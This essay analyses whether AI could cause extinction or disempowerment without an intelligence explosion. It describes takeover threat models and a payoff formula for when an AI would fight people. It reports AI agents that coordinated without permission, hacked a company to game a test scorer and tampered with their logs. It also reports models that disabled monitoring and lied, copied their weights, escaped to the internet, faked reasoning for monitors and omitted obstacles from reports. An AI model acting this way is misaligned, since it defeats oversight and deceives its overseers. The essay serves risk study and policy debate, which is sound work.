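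*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American, describes a 2025 study by a team at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who wrote the article, worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and left aside whether it would want to.

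The RAND team concluded that AI probably couldn't wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. A pandemic was a more plausible threat. But a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the team thought that enough of certain much more powerful greenhouse gases could. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying it was unclear how AI might help bring this about.

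According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

The last of these is the hardest for a human-level population to meet. A data centre needs electricity, most power stations need fuel, spare parts and staff, and somebody has to repair power lines after storms. Some dams and solar farms might run unattended for a while, but chips also fail, and replacements come from factories that depend on suppliers in many countries. If a tenth of the chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in less than seven years. The Sociable quotes the RAND team's judgment that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly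 shut down".

Greater numbers wouldn't solve this problem. A hundred million engineers without hands could diagnose every fault in the power grid but repair only the ones in the software. They would need robots able to do nearly all the physical work that keeps computers running, including making and repairing robots.

Robots in 2026 are a long way from that. They do best in factories and warehouses, where people have arranged the surroundings for them. Repair work is much less predictable, because a technician may have to find a leak in a cramped basement or free a rusted bolt. Chan and colleagues (September 2026) expect AI research to be automated before most other work, partly because it is mainly digital. That suggests human-level AI could arrive well before robots that can replace electricians and mechanics.

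Better robot software might come quickly, since AI systems could help write it, but building the robots would take longer. Replacing millions of miners, drivers, technicians and factory workers would require an enormous number of machines, and somebody would first have to build the factories to make them. Until then, human-level systems that killed everyone would soon stop running too, because they would have killed the workers they depend on.

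That makes extinction unlikely soon after human-level AI arrives, at least if the systems aim to survive. A system indifferent to its own survival could still try to cause extinction, but it would have to kill everyone before the power failed, and the RAND team expected the last survivors to be the hardest to reach.

The study is limited by its starting hypothesis that AI is not conclusively a threat, which puts the burden of proof on those who think it is. Its failure to find a convincing scenario among three kinds of attack also doesn't mean that none exists. The team warned that several attacks together could be worse than any one of them, and that a collapsing society would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. Even so, the argument about maintenance applies to any method that kills nearly everyone, including those the team didn't consider.

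### Could they rule people instead?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). It argues that people who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 percent of the country's 9 million people. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, if it wanted to.

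One reader objected that this unfairly changes the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. The objection is fair, but it means RAND's results are little reassurance about disempowerment. AI systems that ruled people could keep them working in the power stations and chip factories, which would avoid the maintenance problem that makes causing extinction so difficult.

However, the Dutch example supports the Observatory's argument less than it seems to. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that was already in the country and could occupy it. A population of AI systems would have no soldiers unless people or robots fought for it. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. AI systems that controlled the whole world would face no outside enemy, but they would first have to gain control everywhere.

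Rulers can govern with very few people of their own. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior British officials governed some 300 million people in India, with the help of a large army and many Indian soldiers, clerks and policemen. AI systems that controlled payments, communications and official records might rule through people in a similar way. Workers might prefer to be free, but one who refused an order alone could lose their income or be arrested by others who still obeyed.

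But AI systems would depend on their subjects more than the British did. A colonial governor with a stock of food could survive a month-long strike, but a data centre stops without electricity, and its backup generators need fuel. If enough power workers refused to cooperate at the same time, they could shut the systems down, so the systems would have to keep those workers loyal, afraid or unaware of what was happening.

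The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a similar outcome, loss of control, as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The abilities it lists as relevant include planning, deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-replication. None of them requires a body, and skilled people have most of them to some degree. But experts disagree about which abilities, in what combination and at what level, would be enough to cause loss of control.

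The review finds early signs of these abilities in laboratory tests, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated monitoring and later made false statements about it. In another test, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). But models couldn't reliably get through the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The review came out in February 2026, and its self-copying results include tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are much older than the best systems of late 2026. These results are therefore a poor guide to what current systems can do, and an even poorer one to human-level AI.

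Physical limits may matter more for keeping power than for gaining it. Systems that ruled through people would remain vulnerable until robots could do the essential work, and building those robots might take decades. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and somebody has to set up supply chains for specialised materials. Delay would give people more chances to win back control. But if they had not succeeded by the time robots could replace their labour, they would lose their strongest means of resistance. Their loss of control could then become permanent, and human extinction would become physically possible.

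### What about harm that people could recover from?

A large but recoverable catastrophe requires much less, because the systems wouldn't have to survive without people or hold on to power afterwards. A nuclear war would qualify, and even a few misfired nuclear weapons could kill millions.

Most hacking would do far less harm than a world war. A financial crash can ruin people all over the world without killing many of them directly, and engineers can usually restart a power grid within days. To do as much harm, AI systems would probably have to trigger a war, help to spread a disease, or disable essential services for months. Each of these involves a physical step at which people might stop the AI systems, such as a launch procedure that requires several officers to agree.

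A failed takeover could also cause harm. Suppose AI systems run hospital schedules, food deliveries and power grids, and people discover that many of these systems are working against their owners. People might have to switch them all off within a day. They would keep control of their future, but they would have to run everything by hand, and many might have forgotten how. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to find tumours without AI had fallen by 6 percent three months after they started using AI to help. After twenty years of relying on AI, a hospital might have nobody left who had ever done the work unaided, and training new staff would take years.

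## Would the copies share an aim and act together?

Millions of human-level systems are no threat if they honestly do the work they are given. The human-level argument holds only if they are misaligned and act together against people. Karnofsky assumes both in his Cold Takes essay and leaves the reasons for later essays.

### Slow research doesn't improve a system's aims

Neither premise depends on how fast AI improves. Training can go wrong in the same ways whether a company's research is speeding up or slowing down, and Thorstad's five reasons for doubting explosive growth give no reason to doubt the two theses about motives.

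He does raise one doubt about them in a footnote, which is that more intelligent systems might also be better at moral reasoning, and this could make them safer if they cared about morality. That is a reason to worry less about superintelligence, but not about human-level AI. Humans have fought wars despite their capacity for moral reasoning, and a bottleneck that held AI at human level would presumably hold its moral reasoning there too.

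Other doubts about motives don't depend on the pace of research either. Bales and colleagues report that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined several aims that supposedly serve almost any goal, and found a plausible case for only some of them. He reached his negative results by assuming that a system's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, which isn't how companies choose what to train. Companies might train systems to have modest goals. But Carlsmith argues that developers may deliberately build systems with goals because they are especially useful for complicated work, or that training for such work may produce goals nobody planned.

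A more practical objection is that people design these systems and can refuse to release dangerous ones, since a catastrophe would be bad for business. Bales and colleagues answer that good intentions help only if developers can foresee the bad behaviour. If they can't, slower research won't by itself improve a system's aims, though it may give people more time to discover them.

### When would a fight be worth the risk?

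Research bottlenecks could still affect what misaligned systems do, because whether a conflict is worth starting depends partly on the chance of winning. Suppose a system values victory over people at *V*, defeat at *D* and peaceful cooperation at *C*, and would win with probability *p*. Fighting has the higher expected value only if

$$pV+(1-p)D>C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C-D}{V-D}$$

If victory is worth 100 to an AI system, defeat 0 and cooperation 10, the system does better by fighting when its chance of winning is above 10 percent. If cooperation is worth 40, that chance must be above 40 percent. A superintelligence that was almost certain to win would fight in both cases. A group of human-level systems might not, because people could cut the power. A bottleneck that prevents superintelligence can therefore make conflict less attractive even if everyone's aims stay the same.

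People could also make cooperation more attractive. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems legal rights to own property and make contracts. They argue that people and misaligned AI systems would otherwise each have reason to strike first, and that these rights would let both sides gain from trade. The proposal seems to suit human-level systems best, since they would need people to run power stations and build chips. A superintelligence with its own robots might need nothing that people could sell.

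One objection is that people may not offer a deal. A developer that finds that a system is misaligned will probably retrain or delete it. If the system expects this even if it cooperates, and regards it as no better than defeat, any chance of winning is enough reason to fight.

Some goals also leave little room for compromise. Suppose a system wants as many computers as possible working on proofs, and values each additional computer as much as the first. It would give up a secure 1 percent of the world's computers for a 2 percent chance of getting them all. Most people wouldn't take a similar gamble with their homes, because a hundredth house is worth far less to them than the first.

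Trade could also change the balance of power, because copies that owned property could buy more chips. A deal that suited both sides when the copies had a 5 percent chance of winning a conflict might no longer suit the copies at 60 percent. In an intelligence explosion, that chance might rise from 5 to 95 percent within months, so neither side could trust the other to keep its promises. Slower progress would help, because people would have several years to see whether the systems kept to the terms and to offer better ones. But the balance would still shift as companies built more data centres.

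The calculation also treats the copies as a single agent. A copy that attacked people by itself would almost certainly fail, so its decision would depend on how many others it expected to join. Karnofsky imagines that malicious systems would mostly behave well while they waited for a chance to team up. If he is right, years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that the systems were aligned. But waiting makes sense only for a system whose aims last for years, not for a copy that cares only about finishing a six-hour job.

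### Would copies of one model want the same thing?

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they all have whatever tendencies its training produced. Human conspirators have to find others who share their aims, and they risk exposure whenever they approach someone. But a copy could predict much of another copy's response from how it would respond itself. The similarity also helps people, because when they test one copy and find a dangerous tendency, they learn something about all the others.

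Copies with the same weights needn't share an aim. When two copies of a chess program play each other, each tries to win for its own side. Similarly, if training leaves every copy trying to complete its own task, copies that work for rival banks will compete as the banks do. They would share an aim only if each wanted the same result in the world, such as more computers for AI systems in general, no matter which copy brought it about.

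The copies will also differ in their instructions, information and supervision. One may spend months managing a warehouse while another answers medical questions under constant review. Experiments could test whether such differences matter more than the shared weights, and in July 2026 OpenAI accidentally ran something close to such an experiment.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skills, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible, and an agent stuck on one left a message on a shared server asking for ideas. Other agents found it, and within a few hours more than 50 were writing to one another. About 1,200 eventually used this improvised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

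These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had six days to study about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. That was far too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI models for the analysis, and they warn that those models are often unreliable.

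The agents were trying to get a passing score. They had quickly worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for, but they thought an automated scorer would also check how they got those answers. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 and a wish to help other agents in 21.

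The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the scorer never checked their method, so breaking into another company did nothing to improve their scores. Their mistake is a reason for caution about the bargaining argument, because human-level systems will avoid a fight they would probably lose only if they judge their chances well.

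The incident is strong evidence that AI systems can act together without permission and without an intelligence explosion. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate, yet they divided the work and set up rules for shared equipment. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined it. Agents often understood one another's very short messages immediately, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

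Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a stronger conclusion in *Import AI 471* (Clark 2026), where he worries that AI systems are both better at coordinating than people and much faster. The agents were certainly fast, but Wijk and colleagues also found conflicts and duplicated work, and couldn't tell how much of the cooperation helped the agents and how much distracted them. OpenAI describes one agent complaining that another had ignored its requests to pause. Hundreds of agents also spent days trying to fool a check that didn't exist, as one would expect if copies share blind spots.

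Some agents that found the board refused to take part in the attack, and others objected to particular steps. When one agent suggested asking a real researcher for access to some data, another vetoed the idea and the first dropped it. But such misgivings rarely made much difference. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task and then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In all the transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

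The same model can behave very differently in different circumstances. OpenAI had run the test without many of the safeguards it gives its customers' systems. In a test it designed afterwards, the model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is evidence that copies with the same weights don't have to act alike.

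But a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a very large population. If one copy in ten would misbehave under the worst conditions, one in a thousand would still misbehave under the better ones, or 20,000 copies out of 20 million.

Those copies might also win over others. OpenAI lists agents adopting one another's goals among the patterns that contributed to the incident. One agent paused when it recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but carried on after another agent told it to go ahead. The copies may therefore not need to share an aim from the start, if a few have a harmful aim and the rest are easily led. But people might also be able to break up such a group by sending it false messages.

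### A test score or a lasting aim?

The incident is much weaker evidence of an aim that would set AI systems against humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test that would end within days. They tried to tamper with the records of their actions, but as far as the investigators could tell, they did this to fool the automated scorer. Their written reasoning rarely showed an interest in deceiving people.

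The agents looked for more access than their tasks required. Among the 100 agents whose reasoning the AI model classified, 66 showed an interest in passwords or equipment that the group could share. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and collected access and information for the group. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts this behaviour, because access helps with many tasks. But the agents sought access to computers that might help them pass, and nothing in their reasoning suggests they wanted to rule anyone.

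Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post written before the investigators published their findings, treats the attack as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. It suggests that training for success could give a system several goals at once: completing its current task, repeating whatever helped it succeed before, and gaining abilities that make it more successful in general. The goal of gaining abilities would persist across tasks, so it could make a misaligned population dangerous in the way Karnofsky imagines.

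Some of what the agents did is hard to explain if each cared only about its own score. Several risked or gave up their chance of passing so that the others could learn more about the scorer. But these agents often thought they had already ruined their chances or had little time left. Another agent abandoned an experiment minutes before it finished its task because the experiment might have kept it from passing. The agents seem to have cared about their own tasks and been somewhat inclined to help one another, which is less than a shared plan.

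The cooperation did outlast individual agents. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time. A few days earlier, OpenAI's security team had rebuilt the server without understanding the messages on it, which cleared a previous board, and the agents soon built another. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training agents to work in teams, and found that severe cases of unauthorised communication became more common during a training run. This suggests new copies of the model would probably cooperate in the same way, even if none of them had a goal that lasted beyond its task.

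The agreement with OpenAI also barred the outside investigators from examining whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how their behaviour had arisen in training. These questions matter most for the premise about misalignment.

Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she personally considers the incident a major warning shot, and that it might be the last one people get. That seems a reasonable description of what the agents did, even though their motive was trivial, because breaking into a company to pass a test takes the same skills as breaking in for a worse reason.

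### What if rival companies own the copies?

All the agents in the incident belonged to OpenAI, and most were copies of one internal research model. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The incident therefore shows that agents running on two different models from the same company can cooperate, but not that agents from different companies would.

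Slower progress gives rivals time to catch up, which makes a singleton less likely. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others, and that the spread of AI capabilities could help preserve those checks.

Suppose five companies each run 20 million copies. If only one company's copies turn against people, they face 80 million other AI workers as well as humanity. All 100 million could still act together, but five separately trained models would have to end up on the same side.

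Karnofsky's reply that such rivalry wouldn't protect people holds only if the systems have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate. Systems across the industry could have such goals, since companies that use similar training methods may make similar mistakes. But they wouldn't necessarily be willing to coordinate. One system might aim to maximise trading profits and another to prove theorems. People might reject both aims, but the systems would still compete for the same computers.

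The two systems might form an alliance anyway, because people could switch both of them off. Human rivals have done this, as when Britain and the Soviet Union fought Germany together and became opponents again within a few years. But each system would have to find the other, communicate without either company noticing, and trust the other not to turn on it after they had won.

Each copy would also have to trust the others not to report it. A reliable reward for exposing plots would make cooperating with people more attractive and joining a plot riskier. The Hugging Face incident is discouraging because no agent in the transcripts reported the others. But some of the few that considered it saw no easy way to contact a human, which developers could provide.

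Karnofsky's reply therefore assumes that the systems of competing companies would form an alliance, which nobody has yet observed. The reply would depend less on such an alliance if the systems were not really separate. A company with a slightly better model might win most of the customers, or its rivals might train their models on its output. Most of the world's copies could then descend from one or two models, even if dozens of companies were running them.

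## Do the bottlenecks give people time to prevent a catastrophe?

Even if AI copies run by rival companies formed an alliance, people might notice and stop it, given enough time. Bottlenecks could provide that time by delaying the first human-level system or by keeping later systems near human level for longer. People can prepare before the first system arrives, but they have to guess what they are preparing for. After that they can study a real system, which can also harm them.

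### Do the bottlenecks delay human-level AI?

Falling research productivity hasn't stopped progress so far, because companies have kept hiring researchers and buying computers. Thorstad calls the chip industry's ever-growing effort unsustainable, and the same may be true of AI. But if human-level AI is already close, spending needs to keep growing for only a few more years to reach it.

Training data might run short before money does. According to Chan and colleagues, internet data is growing too slowly to support even today's rate of progress after 2028. Training on problems that a computer can check has partly made up for this in mathematics and coding. But if that method works badly for skills that depend on judgment, AI could stay below human level for a long time.

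Research labour, however, is becoming less scarce. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI did 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic was assessing its own work, and the best systems still have obvious gaps. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

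OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own measurements of its progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. The measure, log-perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before, and a lower score is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of the scores. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, at about 0.76, began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI says its progress sped up sharply in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly because AI did some of the work.

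If OpenAI is right that most of the acceleration came from people spending more, this was not an intelligence explosion. But there is also little sign of a bottleneck. We can't predict from the scores when human-level AI will arrive, since Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because they are about different things. Besides the forecasts that Bales and colleagues report, Thorstad cites two surveys of AI researchers published in 2016, one by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom and one by Katja Grace and colleagues.

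| Forecast | Year of forecast or publication | What it predicts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 2026 | AI can do AI research projects that take people months | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus | 2024 | Human-level AI | 2032 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | 50 percent chance that general-purpose AI surpasses people | 2047 |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | 2016 | 50 percent chance of human-level AI | 2050 |
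| Grace and colleagues' survey | 2016 | 50 percent chance of human-level AI | about 2056 |

The earliest date is for a narrower achievement than human-level AI, and Chan and colleagues call the extrapolations behind it tentative. The latest dates come from surveys that are ten years old. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an earlier date than those in either 2016 survey, although the questions weren't identical. Relying on a delay of several decades would be unwise, but the evidence doesn't rule one out.

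A delay could also make the first population of copies larger. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky notes that his estimates of the number of copies would only be higher for a later date. If the world's AI computing power kept growing at its recent pace, a company that could run 20 million copies today could run about 720 million in three years, assuming its share of the chips and the computing power each copy needs stayed the same. This applies when difficult research causes the delay. If a shortage of chips or electricity causes it, the population would grow less.

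### What would extra years near human level allow?

Without an explosion, far more capable systems wouldn't quickly replace the first human-level ones, so people could fix the problems they found in one system before the next arrived. Suppose it takes eighteen months to find out why a system deceives its users and to correct it. If a much better system appeared every three months, the developer would be six generations ahead by then, and the correction might no longer work. If one appeared every three years, the correction would be ready before the system it was made for was replaced.

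Physical defences, such as stockpiles of vaccine, would benefit even more. Chan and colleagues expect many legal, institutional and physical safeguards to take years.

Computer security defenders also need time. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with strict safeguards because both are very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI says the safeguards also block some legitimate security research. For now, defenders in the company's special security programme get earlier models. Slower AI progress would give defenders longer to repair software before attackers had equally good tools.

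Chan and colleagues also suggest that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond. Mathematics may be the first example. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. But AI may also become superhuman at hacking early, and Karnofsky's copies could do a lot of damage with that ability alone.

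People can also supervise a system more easily while it is no smarter than they are. An editor can check an article by a writer as good as herself, but not a proof she can't follow. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, quotes a researcher who expects models smarter than people to be able to trick them, which would defeat many current safety methods. A bottleneck near human level would delay the arrival of such models.

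It wouldn't make supervision easy, though. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning completely or write a misleading version to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to Mills, those models don't yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. So people can lose track of what a system is doing before it becomes superintelligent.

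### Could people leave the work until later?

If bottlenecks push the danger further into the future, they also give people a reason to put off dealing with it. This is the last of Thorstad's three hurdles for arguments for catastrophe that don't assume an intelligence explosion. He doubts that research on today's systems will help with very different ones, and he expects later generations to be richer and better informed.

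He reasons similarly about windfall clauses, under which AI companies would have to share any profits above a certain level. If AI is about to cause runaway economic growth, he considers such profits one of the most important policy issues today. If growth will be slower, he thinks the clauses are still important but less urgent.

Waiting makes sense when research depends on the design of a particular system, because people can study the design once it exists. In the meantime, they can save money for that research. A fund of $1 million that earned 5 percent a year after inflation would be worth about $2.65 million in twenty years.

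Waiting makes less sense for work that takes a long time, such as passing laws or training inspectors, especially when nobody knows the deadline. Suppose the preparations take five years, and human-level AI has a 20 percent chance of arriving in four years and an 80 percent chance of arriving in twenty. People who waited ten years to begin would still finish in time if it arrived in twenty years, but they would have done nothing if it arrived in four. If they began now, they would have four-fifths of the work done even if it arrived in four years.

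Later generations will also be better informed only if somebody collects the information. Chan and colleagues say that much of the evidence about the automation of AI research exists only inside the companies. Current reporting rules either don't properly cover systems used internally or don't specify which figures companies must report. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports, including how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Those figures would make it much easier to measure the bottlenecks.

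Thorstad's hurdle is therefore a good reason to leave some technical research until later, but not to delay laws, physical defences and record-keeping. The objection would be stronger if people could be confident that human-level AI was many decades away.

### Do bottlenecks slow safety research too?

More time helps only if people use it to reduce the risk, and safety researchers face many of the same bottlenecks. They run out of easy ideas, need computing power for experiments and have to wait for training runs. If a shortage of computing power halved the pace of all AI research, human-level AI might arrive in twenty years instead of ten, but safety research would by then have made only the progress it would otherwise have made in ten. The delay would still help lawmakers and people who build physical defences, because their work doesn't depend on the same computers.

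An intelligence explosion might help safety researchers, since AI systems could do safety research too. Chan and colleagues report that AI working without supervision has already found better solutions to one safety research problem than human experts did. If AI sped up all research equally, a bottleneck would delay the solutions along with the dangers.

Equal speed seems unlikely, though. AI systems improve fastest at tasks with a clear measure of success, and it is easier to measure whether a model solves more problems than whether it would behave well when nobody was watching. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects AI to help with safety research, but probably not enough to keep up if the initial training of models improves as fast as it might. He thinks such rapid improvement could begin as soon as 2027. He also expects current methods of checking models for dangerous aims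 to become less effective, and models to become more aware of when someone is testing or training them.

Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research may lose the skills they need to notice problems. An intelligence explosion would therefore probably widen the gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it. Bottlenecks that prevented an explosion would help, though less than one might expect from the number of extra years.

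### What if the danger simply lasts longer?

A long period with misaligned human-level systems could be more dangerous than a short one. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is *p* in every year that such systems are in use. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 1 percent, the total risk is about 5 percent over five years and 26 percent over thirty. An intelligence explosion that lasted two years with a risk of 10 percent a year would have a total risk of 19 percent, so thirty years of slower progress would be more dangerous overall. This comparison assumes that the danger ends with the explosion, for example because people or AI systems learn how to make AI safe. If misaligned systems are still in use afterwards, the risk continues in later years.

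The yearly risk could also change. If safety work halved it every five years, starting from 1 percent, the total over thirty years would be about 9 percent instead of 26. But the risk could rise instead. In Karnofsky's scenario, the systems' numbers and their role in the economy grow while they wait, so their chance of winning a conflict improves. The first ten years could then be much safer than the next ten. A slow period is safer only if people reduce the risk faster than the systems' growing power raises it.

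People could also lose control without any conflict. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that society's reliance on AI may slowly deepen until people have little influence over the institutions they depend on. Governments need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have a reason to consider what people want. If a government raised most of its money from a few AI companies and used AI systems to run its offices and army, a general strike would put much less pressure on it. Chan and colleagues say that automating important state functions could also reduce the number of people whose support a leader needs to seize power.

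Gradual loss of control doesn't require the copies to share an aim or plan an attack. A city could let an AI system prepare its budget, then choose its contractors, then settle complaints about them, and have good reasons for every step. After twenty years, the council might still formally be in charge even though none of its members understood how the city worked.

Bottlenecks give little protection against this kind of loss, because AI systems don't need to get any smarter for people to rely on them more. Slow change may also cause less alarm than sudden change, but it gives voters and courts more chances to reverse bad decisions. It is unclear which effect would be stronger.

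### How did people respond to the warnings of 2026?

Events in 2026 offer some evidence on whether people use the time they have. In September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, after a pause of at most a month.

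OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year, in which they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this.

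Both companies also delayed or paused some work. According to Exame, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, and Anthropic paused some of the tests that gave its models internet access. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security. Such delays can put a company behind its competitors, so the warnings had some effect.

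But neither company stopped releasing models altogether. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Infobae reports that it is OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for self-improvement. OpenAI compares that rating to giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer. In two tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI reduced the problem by adding instructions to its programming tool and says it is still investigating.

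Mills's sources said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some think the companies should stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Some people suggest keeping the most powerful models inside the companies, but Anthropic's spokesperson said this doesn't make a model safe. The Hugging Face attack supports that claim, since unreleased models carried it out.

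The US government has asked for less than many of those employees want. Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president presented the accord of 29 September as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that the commitments, which cover controls and audits, are voluntary, though over time they could affect what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. An executive order from the same day directs government agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and puts no duties on companies.

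The government followed this up in the autumn. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) covers the creation of a new federal group in October. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies that had signed the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what they agreed:

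- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum standards for its internal controls.
- By the same day, each will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether the company is complying.

If the companies meet these dates, the minimum standards will be in place about six and a half months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is fairly quick for a government and six competing companies. But if AI research had been running ten times as fast, those months would have brought more than five years' worth of progress, and the standards might have been out of date before they took effect. Bottlenecks that prevent such a speed-up therefore make even an ordinary political response more useful.

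Some Democrats in Congress want to go further. IBTimes UK's *Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* reports that Representative Greg Casar wants the public to hear directly from the employees who raised the alarm, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until next year. Their statements call for action but don't set new rules.

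In 2022, Karnofsky imagined AI systems causing scattered trouble that wouldn't make the whole world stop using AI. That describes 2026 quite well, although the Hugging Face agents were only trying to pass a test. People responded, usually within weeks or months, but mostly with short pauses and voluntary promises. A more harmful incident might bring a stronger response, but it might also come too late to serve as a warning.

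Pachocki's proposal would make the time available to prevent a catastrophe depend less on luck. Leading developers would agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to go beyond the first limit until they could monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed standard. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR who isn't sure perplexity is the right measure but prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently. A limit on computing power would not account for those gains.

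OpenAI published its figures, which gave competitors a clearer view of its position and suggests that it takes the proposed limit seriously. But Exame notes that the proposal doesn't commit any company to stopping. If only one company kept to the limit, it could fall behind its rivals, and the most capable systems would then belong to companies that hadn't promised to stop.

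## How much should the objections lower an estimate of total risk?

Anyone who accepts the case against an intelligence explosion should probably worry less about AI, but how much less depends on how dangerous AI would be without one. A formula from probability theory separates the two questions. Let *E* be an intelligence explosion and *C* a catastrophe caused by AI, both before some fixed date such as 2070. An explosion either happens or doesn't, so the total risk is

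$$P(C)=P(E)\,P(C\mid E)+P(\text{no }E)\,P(C\mid\text{no }E)$$

Here $P(E)$ is the chance of an explosion, and $P(C\mid E)$ is the chance of a catastrophe if one happens. Thorstad's five reasons count directly against $P(E)$. The last factor, $P(C\mid\text{no }E)$, is the chance of a catastrophe without an explosion. It covers futures in which AI reaches human level and then improves slowly, and futures in which AI never reaches human level.

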